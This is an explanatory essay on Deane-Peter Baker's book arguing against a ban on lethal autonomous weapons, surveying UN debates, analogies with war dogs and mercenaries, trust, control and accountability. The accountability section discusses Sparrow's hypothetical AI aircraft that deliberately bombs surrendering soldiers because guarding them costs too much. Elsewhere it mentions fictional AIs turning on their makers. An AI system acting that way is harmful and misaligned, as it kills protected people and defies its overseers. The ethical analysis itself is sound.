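# Deane-Peter Baker's "Should We Ban Killer Robots?" and the case for banning autonomous weapons

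## The book and the ban it opposes

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots, and governments have argued at the United Nations since 2013 over whether to outlaw them. In his 140-page book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker argues that the ethical objections to these weapons are significant but do not justify a ban, even when taken together.

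Baker is Professor of Ethics at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus that works with Australia's defence academy. He served in the British and South African armed forces and, according to The Conversation's *Deane-Peter Baker*, came to Canberra from a post at the US Naval Academy. His book *Just Warriors, Inc.* (2011) is about the ethics of private military contractors. From 2017 to 2019 he sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a network of researchers set up to give non-partisan guidance to delegations at the UN talks. He told UNSW that *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* brings together the views he formed there and in later policy work. According to UNSW's *Professor Deane Baker*, his team won a multi-million-dollar contract in 2024 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of military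 uses of autonomy.

This helps explain the attitude behind Baker's arguments, though it doesn't settle whether they are sound. In a 2018 article for The Strategy Bridge, *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, he wrote that war needs "rugged and realistic rules" that self-interested states might keep.

### Which weapons are at issue

Many writers start from a definition that the US Department of Defense gave in November 2012, which Burri quotes in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2017). Under this definition, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". This excludes remotely piloted drones, because autonomy in this debate concerns choosing and attacking targets and has little to do with who does the flying. Such a drone may hold its own course and altitude, but a crew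 on the ground watches the video, chooses the target and fires.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon that warships carry against incoming missiles, is harder to classify. A missile may leave only seconds to respond, so in automatic mode the gun detects, tracks and fires without anyone approving the shot. The crew switches the mode on and can switch it off. Read literally, the Pentagon's definition makes the Phalanx an autonomous weapon, and navies have had it for decades. A photograph of the Phalanx in The Strategy Bridge carries the caption that lethal autonomous weapons are already in use, "depending on the definition". The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, wrote some years before Baker's book that such weapons "do not generally exist today". Both statements can be true because they rely on different definitions.

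The short definition leaves out what sets the ship's gun apart. The gun stays on the ship, it fires at missiles and aircraft, and a crew decides when it runs. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* acknowledges that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but within limits on their type, their running time, the area they cover and the surroundings they work in. These are differences of degree, so anyone who wants to ban "autonomous weapons" must either take ship defences away from navies or say how much freedom of place, time and target is too much.

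Baker leaves out weapons with general AI, meaning intelligence that matches or surpasses a human being's. In his first chapter, he rejects the Terminator and HAL 9000 as guides and proposes mercenaries and military dogs as better comparisons. He expects many autonomous weapons to run on "relatively pedestrian algorithms". A weapon with general AI would raise the question of whether the machine itself could be held responsible for its actions. It is widely agreed that a merely autonomous weapon cannot be, which is why opponents fear that nobody will be.

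### The law and the forum

The law of armed conflict already governs any attack that an army makes with autonomous weapons. Two of its rules come up constantly in the debate. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Sensors and software may come to recognise targets well, which is part of distinction. Sceptics doubt that anyone can program proportionality, because it involves weighing two unlike things, civilian harm and military gain. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also calls on states to examine new weapons and methods of warfare. The dispute over a ban is about whether these general rules are enough or whether autonomous weapons need one of their own.

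States have mostly debated a ban within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework with 128 member states. The treaty covers weapons that governments consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate, and Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* cites incendiary devices and blinding lasers as examples. Its members agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, held a first informal meeting attended by 87 nations in 2014, and set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts in 2016.

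The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so a few unwilling states can hold up the rest. Baker observed in 2022 that less developed states tended to favour a ban and that powerful, technologically advanced ones did not, and the split has lasted. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026), Edwards reported the campaigners' count of 130 countries for a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. That month's conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and postponed the matter to 2028, as Stanciuc wrote in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). A "legally binding instrument" need not be a ban, however, so the 130 countries do not necessarily all support one.

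### What the campaigners asked for, and what they ask for now

Opponents of autonomous weapons organised early. Four researchers, including the philosopher Rob Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In October 2012, seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* gives their aim as "a preemptive prohibition on the development, production, and use" of fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said that robots able to target and kill without human intervention "should never be built". RTTNews' *Global Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Launched* described the demand as a "preemptive and comprehensive ban", which states would enact through a treaty and national laws.

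The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has grown to more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, according to its *About Us* page. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021 and remains on its twelve-member steering committee, alongside Amnesty International, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Privacy International and the Buddhist association Soka Gakkai International. Several coalition members had earlier campaigned for the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions.

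The closest precedent, though, is the blinding laser. Human Rights Watch helped to secure a ban on that weapon in 1995, before it came into wide use, and this is what "preemptive" means here. The attraction is plain enough: governments give up a weapon more easily when their armies do not yet depend on it. The price is that they must judge it on forecasts. By the end of 2016, 19 states had endorsed the call to ban autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 2015 asked for less, as the philosopher Don Howard notes in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022), since it sought to ban only offensive autonomous weapons. (Howard, like Baker, opposes a ban.)

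The Campaign's present position is a two-tier approach: prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* begins from a wide definition, taking in every weapon that applies force on the basis of sensor inputs "rather than an immediate human command". Within that range the Campaign wants states to prohibit two groups:

- systems that do not allow meaningful human control, for instance because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate;
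- systems that target people, even when a human being does control them.

All other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, subject to what the Campaign calls positive obligations. Users would have to understand how the weapon works and the particular setting in which they mean to use it well enough to predict its effects. The proposal relies heavily on "meaningful human control", the degree of human judgement over a weapon's use that campaigners and many states want to require. They have not agreed on exactly what that means.

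This programme is older than the label "two-tier". Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policymakers published three months before Baker's book, already paired prohibitions with positive obligations. The campaign's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) used the label and maintained that states now broadly understood such an approach to be necessary. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked in November 2026 for prohibitions on much the same two groups of weapons.

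The change is only partly a retreat from the demand of 2013. The Campaign originally called for a ban on *fully* autonomous weapons, and it still sometimes uses that name for the first of its two prohibited groups, so the new demand includes the old one. The rule against targeting people goes further, because it applies even where a human is in control. The Campaign has also made explicit that some autonomous weapons may stay, presumably including the Phalanx.

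Baker's thesis, as his publisher states it, concerns a ban on "this emerging class of weapon systems". A reader could accept it and still want the two-tier treaty, since reasons too weak to justify banning the whole class may be strong enough to justify banning some of the weapons in it. But Baker and the Campaign still disagree. Baker's preferred comparison is with dogs that special forces train to attack armed people, and a machine that did the same work would clearly be among the weapons the Campaign wants to prohibit.

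Baker's alternative to a ban still includes limits on LAWS. He convened the Canberra Group, whose scholars and practitioners drew up guiding principles for developing and using them. E-International Relations' *Killer Robots*, a collection of articles from April 2020, introduced the principles as a starting point for discussing how these weapons "might be somewhat constrained". Thompson Chengeta, who critiqued the principles in the same collection, complained of "banphobia" in Geneva and contended that people who want regulation, human control or a ban all seek the same thing. They may share a purpose, but they would disagree about whether an army could field an autonomous weapon against enemy infantry.

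### The thesis and the two families of objection

After an introduction, the first chapter sets up the comparisons with animals and mercenaries. The second chapter is "Trust, Trustworthiness and Reliability", the third is "Control and Accountability" and the fourth is "Motives and Dignity". The conclusion returns to the question in the title.

Baker argues that the objections to autonomous weapons fall short of justifying a ban, so he does not need to show that the weapons are good. He does report their supporters' arguments that robots can take on dull, dirty and dangerous work, that they do not get scared or angry, and that a ban would give an advantage to malign actors who ignored it.

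The phrase "even when considered together" makes his task harder, because several objections might each fall short of justifying a ban but justify one in combination. In his chapter *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021), the forerunner of the book, Baker concluded that some of the most common objections were "overstated, misguided, or otherwise dependent on outside circumstance". A misguided objection adds nothing to the combined case for a ban, but one that is overstated or holds only in certain circumstances still adds something.

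Baker sorts the objections into two kinds. The first concerns consequences, since autonomous weapons might be unable to comply with the law of armed conflict and so use force indiscriminately or disproportionately. The second is that it is wrong to let a machine choose to kill a human being, whatever the consequences. Only the second would still apply to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier and weighed civilian harm better than any officer could.

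In his 2018 article, Baker called objections based on the limits of technology "contingent" because they rest on assumptions about what machines can do, and those assumptions may not hold in the future. He took this point from a report the International Committee of the Red Cross had published that April. He added that the objections depend on the setting. An autonomous weapon may never be reliable enough to pick out individual combatants in a crowded city, but it is much easier to imagine one staying within the law while defending a ship against enemy strike aircraft.

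If that is right, these contingent objections support limited remedies. Concerns about today's technology support a moratorium, which Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed in 2013, and concerns about cities support rules for using the weapons there. Contingency therefore weakens the case for a total and permanent ban much more than the case for the two-tier approach, which allows for differences in setting.

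Contingent objections can still be serious. The case against anti-personnel mines rests largely on the technology's inability to distinguish a soldier's footstep from a child's, yet the states that joined the 1997 treaty gave up all such mines without waiting for the technology to improve.

The 2018 article divides objections by whether they depend on the limits of technology, while Baker's 2022 account divides them by whether they depend on consequences. These divisions do not always match. The fear that leaders will go to war more readily when machines bear the risk is a worry about consequences, yet better machines would make it worse, and in 2018 Baker, following the Red Cross, listed it among the objections that do not depend on technology. "Contingent", in his sense, therefore fits the complaint that machines will perform badly, but not every complaint about what will happen if they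 perform well. Baker thought in 2018 that opponents were turning increasingly to objections that no improvement in the technology would remove, and he judged that dignity deserved the most attention of these.

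## War dogs, mercenaries and the question of trust

Baker begins his first chapter by observing that people compare new things to familiar ones, and that a badly chosen comparison misleads them. He rejects the Terminator and HAL 9000 as comparisons because both turn against their human masters, which would require general AI. In 2022 he thought that was a long way off, but AI has since advanced much faster than that suggests. His other reason for setting general AI aside, that it raises a separate question about blaming the machine, has held up better.

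Baker's division between general AI and simple algorithms leaves out many systems in between, such as weapons that keep learning in the field. These fall far short of HAL but are more than simple algorithms. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof pointed out that nobody was sure how existing law applied to them.

### Pigeons, bats and dogs

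Baker prefers to compare LAWS with animals, a comparison he calls "mostly overlooked". Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* (2016) had already made the comparison with marine mammals, and The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* (2017) had made it with military working dogs.

The animals in Baker's examples did very different jobs. During the Second World War the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a glide bomb. The bird sat inside the weapon and watched a screen onto which lenses in the warhead projected the image of a ship. When the image drifted off centre, the pigeon pecked at the controls and brought the bomb back on course. The project ended largely because electronic guidance had improved. A dental surgeon named Lytle Adams proposed another American scheme, which was to fix small incendiary devices to Mexican free-tailed bats and drop them over Japanese cities. The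 bats would roost in the eaves and attics of wood-and-paper houses, and timers would then set off the napalm. Some armed bats escaped at a US base and burned a hangar and a general's car. The scheme was later abandoned because the atomic bomb took priority.

Neither the pigeon nor the bats are much like a LAWS. The pigeon did the work of a missile's guidance system. The bats chose where to go, but nobody could have kept them out of a house full of children, and an army that released them over a city today would violate the principle of distinction. So people don't accept every animal weapon, and one reason to refuse one, as with the bats, is that the user can't limit where the harm falls.

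Baker's most important comparison is between autonomous weapons and combat assault dogs. These dogs, which usually wear a camera, enter buildings ahead of special forces soldiers to look for the enemy. Their trainers teach them to attack any armed person they find. Baker knows of no published objection to this, apart from concern for the dogs.

### The argument from analogy

Put in steps, the comparison gives an argument like this:

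1. An army may release a combat assault dog, which then finds and attacks people without further orders.
2. A LAWS is like the dog in the relevant respects. A human decides when and where to release it, it picks its own target after that, and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.
3. An objection that relies only on these shared features applies to both or to neither.
4. Such an objection therefore cannot condemn the LAWS and spare the dog.

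This modest conclusion doesn't establish that LAWS are acceptable, and anyone who dislikes it can reject the argument's first step and object to war dogs as well.

That first step deserves some scrutiny. Crootof found almost no law on animals that fight, so the lack of objections may mean only that few people have thought about it. Baker also acknowledges that the dog doesn't usually kill anyone. He describes it as part of a lethal combat system because it helps the soldiers behind it use lethal force. A soldier still decides whether the man on the floor is killed or taken prisoner, and opponents of LAWS want humans to keep making that decision.

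Baker's one example of a dog killing someone comes from a newspaper report, which he calls unconfirmed. According to the newspaper's source, gunmen ambushed a British SAS patrol in northern Syria in 2018. The patrol was taking fire from a building, so the handler took off the dog's muzzle and sent the dog inside. The soldiers heard screaming, and then the firing stopped. When they went in, they found the dog standing over a gunman who had bled to death from a torn throat.

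If the report is true, few people would say that the handler did wrong, even though the dog chose whom to attack with no human in the room. That supports Baker. But the handler knew that people in that building were shooting at the patrol, the dog had only one building to search, and the soldiers were close behind. A machine released under the same conditions would also be fairly easy to defend. The case doesn't help us judge a machine that spends a week looking for armed people in a town.

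Dogs and machines also differ in how far a mistake can spread. If one dog has a habit of attacking men who carry tools, the problem is limited to that dog, but the same fault in targeting software would be in every copy, though a correction could reach every copy too. The possible harm also depends on the system's speed and the weapon it uses. Crootof takes from the analyst Paul Scharre the idea of "damage potential", the amount of harm a malfunctioning system could do before its operator could step in. In that time a dog could bite a few times, while a group of armed drones might harm everyone in a street. Crootof adds that some autonomous weapons won't have a single body, since they may be malware or a network of sensors and robots.

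Baker's analogy works well against the view that it is wrong in itself for a weapon to act without further orders, because a war dog does that too, unless the critic can explain why a machine's lack of motives makes it worse than a dog. The analogy is much less effective against fears about consequences, because a large part of what people fear is the scale and speed of autonomous weapons and the fact that they can be copied, none of which applies to dogs.

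### Mercenaries

Baker also compares LAWS with mercenaries, whom he calls contracted combatants so as not to prejudge them. Drawing on papers by Anthony Coady and by Tony Lynch and Adrian Walsh, he finds three objections to mercenaries in Machiavelli's *The Prince*:

- they are not bloodthirsty enough;
- they are untrustworthy, because political power tempts them;
- they lack the right motive for fighting, or have a wrong one.

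The comparison with mercenaries has to work differently, since many people don't accept mercenaries in the first place. Baker asks whether each complaint about them identifies a moral fault. The first is that they hang back when the fighting starts, which he thinks is a problem of effectiveness rather than morality. He takes the opposite fear more seriously, that they might enjoy killing too much, and this leads towards the objection about motives. The second complaint is that they may be tempted to seize power. Baker replies that national armies are at least as tempted, so this gives no reason to single out mercenaries.

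For LAWS, the first complaint becomes a question about whether the weapon works. The second seems not to apply, because a weapon without general AI has no ambitions. But Machiavelli's worry can also apply to the weapon's commander. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will go along with it, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons would let the general manage with fewer accomplices. The fact that national armies are tempted too doesn't answer this worry, because the danger comes from a tempted commander with more obedient forces.

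### Trusting a weapon

In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish the thin trust a soldier may have in a rifle from the thick trust a soldier may have in a comrade. Thin trust means knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, and it is all the trust soldiers need to have in their equipment. Thick trust means knowing why someone acts. Soldiers need to have it in each other because battles produce situations that no training covered, and a soldier who understands a comrade's reasons can still guess what the comrade will do.

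LAWS don't fit either description well. A weapon that adapts to new conditions may surprise its users, which undermines thin trust. It has no human beliefs or desires, and soldiers are unlikely to understand whatever it has instead, which rules out thick trust. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) conclude that, for near-future weapons, more autonomy means less trust. They also find that existing ways of buying weapons, training soldiers and deploying forces give soldiers no way to develop the trust required.

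They do suggest remedies: a specialist handler for each system, training alongside the whole unit, and a development process through which everyone comes to understand the weapon. They model the handler on the people who work with military animals. This suits Baker's comparison but adds a condition to it, because people can rely on an assault dog partly because its handler knows it. *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a British defence training tool based on Baker's book, makes the same point by asking whether a note about feeding times is enough for someone minding a neighbour's unfamiliar dog. It also compares limits on where a weapon may operate to a walled exercise area, and closer control to a shorter leash.

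The philosopher Nathan Wood asks for less than Roff and Danks do. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), he observes that assault dogs and human soldiers are opaque, since nobody can be sure what they will do, yet both can be highly reliable. That seems right, but people have long experience of how dogs go wrong, and software can fail in stranger ways. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues explain in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026) that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can greatly alter what an image-recognition system predicts, and an enemy can make such changes on purpose.

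Baker's own position comes from a wargame of urban battles set in 2035, which he ran with the strategist David Kilcullen. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Can the Robots Save the City?*, the team concluded that armies must match their trust in a system to its trustworthiness, which varies with the setting and the state of the technology. This is sensible advice, but an army can't follow it without a way to measure trustworthiness. Baker's team is helping to develop benchmarks for DARPA that attempt part of this measurement.

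### Control, and knowing the target

Many states and campaigners would rather require meaningful human control than rely on trust. According to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, most proposals for such control follow three conditions from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). The human must be fully aware of what is happening in the target area, have time to deliberate about the target, and be able to call off the attack quickly.

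Baker dislikes the phrase "meaningful human control". In a 2018 essay (Baker, in *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting*), he wrote that he couldn't see how "meaningless" control would be control at all. But an operator with two seconds to approve each target does control the weapon, in that it won't fire without approval, yet contributes hardly any judgement. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases like this.

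Baker instead proposes a "morally appropriate degree of control", which rises with the weapon's potential for unjustified harm and also depends on the setting. He notes that police officers in many countries carry much the same rifles as soldiers, but usually without automatic fire. Automatic fire gives the shooter less control over where each bullet lands, which may be acceptable in battle but almost never is on a city street.

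In the essay's main argument, Baker responds to Human Rights Watch's claim that identifying a legitimate target often depends on subtle cues such as tone of voice and body language. He says this may be true for a soldier at a checkpoint, but a sniper can't hear the target's voice, and a pilot who bombs a suspected command post can't see anyone's posture. If every attacker had to read such cues, armies would have to give up almost all weapons that strike from a distance.

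The International Committee of the Red Cross had a related concern. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon gives it a general description of a target without knowing which object it will strike, where or when, so arguably they don't intend each particular attack. Baker agrees that the Harop, an Israeli munition that can circle over an area until it detects an air-defence radar and then dive at it, is used without this knowledge. But he says the same is true of the Mk 46 torpedo, which entered service in the early 1960s. A helicopter crew releases the torpedo after a brief sonar contact, and it may hit a different enemy submarine from the one they detected. Baker says nobody has suggested that the crew didn't intend the attack.

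Baker is right that a person can intend to hit whatever fits a description, but the description may not be good enough. The torpedo crew has just detected something, and few civilian objects resemble a submarine. It is much harder to describe which armed people on land are targets. In the scenario that Baker's team later wrote for its experiments, civilians carry weapons too, so the gunner must look for hostile intent. A dog trained to attack anyone armed, or a machine with the same rule, would be a poor choice there.

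Baker accepts that the concern about knowledge is legitimate, but he objects to demanding more of autonomous weapons than of the ones armies already use. Holding both to the same standard could still rule out many autonomous weapons in many places. Requiring more or less control depending on the setting is also close to what the campaigners want for the weapons they would regulate rather than prohibit.

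### Fearless machines and fallible soldiers

When supporters of LAWS say that robots don't get scared or angry, they are also questioning how good the human alternative is. Heller cites considerable evidence that fear and fatigue impair human performance. In one study, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. In another, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering, and anxiety almost doubled their error rate, to nearly 20%. After stressful simulated combat, US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs did worse on mental tests than people who are drunk. Heller finds little sign that training can remove such errors. He therefore thinks that meaningful human control puts error-prone humans back in charge, and he favours "meaningful human certification" instead.

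However, this evidence is all about people, so it lowers the standard a machine has to meet without showing that any machine meets it. Heller relies instead on a prediction that, given progress in sensors and AI, it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. Progress since 2023 makes this more believable, but a machine's lack of emotion won't stop it from shooting someone whose surrender it can't recognise.

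Wood thinks it is a mistake to ask whether autonomous weapons are reliable in general. Even a rifle has no single reliability score, because it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine looks after it. His best example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source it can find and usually can't tell a civilian transmitter from a military radar. If it is used where there are both, it may well hit the civilian one. Wood blames the user for this, because the missile is doing what anyone who understood it would expect. By contrast, he thinks an army could defensibly send a fully autonomous system to clear an enemy trench, within a narrow area and time, because artillery could lawfully shell the same trench without anyone making further judgements during the attack.

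That supports Baker's view that such objections are contingent, and it means rules for these weapons need to cover who uses them as well as where. But the same reasoning weakens general praise of machines that never panic. It also implies that safety depends on competent crews, which is less reassuring if the weapons spread to armies or militias that lack such crews.

Paddy Walker reaches a harsher verdict in *War Without Oversight* (2025). According to Callum Hamilton and Benjamin Wood's *Book Review* for the Australian Army, Walker argues that "truly unsupervised" weapons are neither practical nor feasible. No single set of rules could prepare them for the uncertainty of war, and building a machine that understood its surroundings well enough would require unacceptable sacrifices in quality, legality and risk. Even if engineers solved the technical problems, armies could not use such weapons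 lawfully because they would be unsupervised. Walker wants the law to require meaningful human control over when, where and how weapons are used, against whom, and with what effects.

Hamilton and Wood find Walker's book thorough on what drives and limits autonomy but weak on remedies. Walker defines autonomous weapons in several ways, leaves "control" undefined until the second-to-last chapter, and doesn't explain how anyone would measure compliance. They also question his claim that using such weapons hands the decision to kill to a computer, since many practitioners would say that the commander makes that decision by deploying the weapon. Walker's conclusion is compatible with much of what Baker defends. A dog sent into one building with its handler outside is still under some supervision, as is a machine used in the same way.

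### What cadets did with a machine's advice

Baker has since helped to test how soldiers behave when software advises them. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues contrast optimists, who expect such tools to reduce mistakes, with pessimists, who expect soldiers to defer to them, feel less responsible and lose the habit of moral judgement. Both groups assume that soldiers will pay attention to the software.

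In August and September 2024, the team tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away and watched 12 of 24 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached. In one series, the stranger held a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman held a gun or a phone. Some clips carried labels imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial system that identifies objects on a screen, and some labels were wrong. The cadets clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Shooting was correct if the stranger had a weapon. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the labels seemed to make no difference, the team showed darker, blurred footage to another 27.

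Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that the cadets chose correctly 77.6% of the time with clear footage and 69.4% with poor footage, and that the labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. The object the stranger held mattered far more. For a figure in military clothing with a wrong label, the statistical model gave a 94% chance of a correct decision if the object was a rifle and 32% if it was a camera. With blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%. These estimates imply that the cadets would usually have shot the person with the camera. The researchers suspect that the camera's unusual shape confused them. They also describe the cadets as hesitant to fire, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

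Such labels may still matter. The second round had only 27 participants, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The briefing warned everyone that the labels might be wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting them after the first mistake. The participants also had plenty of time to look for themselves. Still, they were mostly confident in their decisions even when they were wrong, which is a problem for anyone who expects a human in control to catch a machine's errors.

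The experiments tested a decision aid, and a cadet made every choice to shoot, so they can't show whether a machine choosing for itself would have done better. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues still argue from the cadets' reliance on their own judgement that autonomous weapons should always have "human-in-the-loop" frameworks, in which a person approves each attack. That requirement would rule out LAWS, because a weapon that always needs a person's approval isn't one. Yet Baker is one of the paper's nine authors, and his wargame team had found that fully autonomous systems would be extremely valuable in some high-intensity combat.

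## Accountability, motives and human dignity

Opponents of LAWS would object even to a perfectly accurate weapon. They argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what it did, that it would kill without a motive, and that it would violate the dignity of the people it killed.

### Who answers for the surrendering soldiers?

The accountability gap is the alleged absence of anyone who can fairly take the blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly. Rob Sparrow gave the best-known version of the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). In premises, it runs roughly like this:

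1. An army may fight only by means that leave someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon kills, it is unfair to hold the programmer or the commander responsible.
3. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
4. There is no other plausible candidate.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for taking an enemy's life, he says, we treat the enemy like vermin, and the dead soldier's relatives never learn who killed him or why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that armies would behave much worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes. He makes an exception for accidents, so the premise excludes only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

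His example is an aircraft, flown by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so who should face it when an AI does it?

Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame the programmer only if the programmer was negligent. If the manufacturer warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. Also, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its designers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares the designers to parents, whom we don't blame for what their children do after leaving home.

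The commander also knew that something might go wrong. Artillery officers answer for shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, makes choices. The more the bombing results from the machine's choice, the less the commander controlled it, and at some point punishing the commander becomes unjust.

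That leaves the machine. Sparrow argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer, and suffer in such a way that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if we punished it while it was innocent. A machine capable of that would be a person. Sending it to war to spare human soldiers would then be pointless, because its death would matter as much as theirs.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) adds the manufacturer to those who might be held responsible, and Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) still finds an "accountability vacuum" wherever meaningful human control is missing. But Sparrow thought that existing autonomous weapons raised no new problem, and his own argument covers only machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values. Baker's LAWS, which run on fairly simple algorithms, may never act that way.

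According to *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military ethics, Baker answers the objection with another dog comparison, likening the person who uses an autonomous weapon to a dog owner. The owner has to train and control the dog, and is still accountable if it unexpectedly attacks someone. By the same reasoning, whoever sent the aircraft is accountable for the prisoners' deaths.

This answer works well if accountability means explaining what happened and making amends, but less well if it means punishment, which is Sparrow's concern, since he is asking about a war crimes trial. When a dog with no history of aggression bites a stranger, we may expect the owner to pay the medical bills, but few of us would want the owner jailed for assault.

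The employer of a contracted combatant is in an easier position than the dog's handler. If a contractor shoots prisoners, a court can try the contractor and then ask whether the employer hired carelessly or gave a bad order. A dog or a LAWS can't take any of the blame, so either the humans involved take all of it or some of it falls on nobody.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the humans who deploy the weapon remain responsible. They start from Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, who are too young to blame but independent enough, he thinks, to make it doubtful that their commanders are to blame. Simpson and Müller think the commanders are clearly to blame. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, armed abducted children and sent them to kill, and he and his lieutenants are responsible for the deaths. Similarly, someone who gives a learner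 driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent. Simpson and Müller accept that real gaps exist. When two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain in 1993, perhaps nobody was fully responsible, assuming that their parents couldn't have foreseen it. That case differs from Kony's because no adult had armed the boys and sent them out.

The officer in Sparrow's example is to blame. It is reckless to give bombs to a machine that might kill prisoners because guarding them would take too many resources, and the machine's independence doesn't excuse the officer. Blame is harder to assign when an officer had good reason to trust the machine.

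For cases like that, Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering the idea of a "tolerance level", which is how reliable a system must be, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk if it fails. If a bridge collapses, the driver is responsible if he took a 7-ton truck over it despite a 5-ton limit, and the builder is responsible if he put too much sand in the concrete. But if the worst flood in 300 years brings down a properly built bridge, it may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons will also cause some deaths for which nobody deserves blame. They think this can be permissible if using the weapons distributes risk fairly, and they want governments to regulate design and manufacture to ensure that it does.

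That seems a better account than Sparrow's, though governments would find it hard to apply. They would have to decide how often a weapon may bomb people who are surrendering, and then find a way to test whether it stays within that limit. Until they do, an officer can't know whether it is reasonable to trust the weapon.

A ban on LAWS wouldn't remove the problem either. Sparrow points out that it also arises when software identifies hostile aircraft for a fighter pilot who makes the final decision. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from an American defence institute, argues that AI can improve accountability. Human decisions in battle have always been opaque, whereas a machine can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. Such records would help investigators and grieving relatives. But they wouldn't settle whether the commander deserves punishment,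 and a log of what a learning system detected may not show why it fired.

This objection may not apply to a perfectly accurate weapon. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins repeat a point that two of them had made earlier. If the weapon never makes a mistake, it is mysterious why it should matter that nobody could take the blame if it did. Sparrow can reply that someone should take responsibility for lawful killings too. But then his concern shifts from trials to what we owe the enemy, which is also the subject of the dignity objection.

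### Killing without a motive

Mercenaries have long had a reputation for killing for the wrong reason, money, but the objection to LAWS is that they kill for no reason at all. As Skerker and colleagues present the argument, a soldier who kills in war must do so for the right reasons. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. Machines have none of these, so they can't meet the requirement, however well they select their targets.

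Skerker and colleagues trace the concern about motives to Augustine and Aquinas, who cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as the soldier's actions. They also see that the objection can also favor machines, because a machine can't kill for the wrong reasons any more than for the right ones. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, we would have a reason to replace them with machines. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both the motive objection and Sparrow's responsibility gap argument, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

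Baker's two comparisons suggest a reply to the objection about motives, which looks like one of those he called overstated. The dog that reportedly killed a gunman in Syria wasn't motivated by a just cause, but its handler had a good reason to release it. A contracted combatant may care only about the pay and still obey every rule of war.

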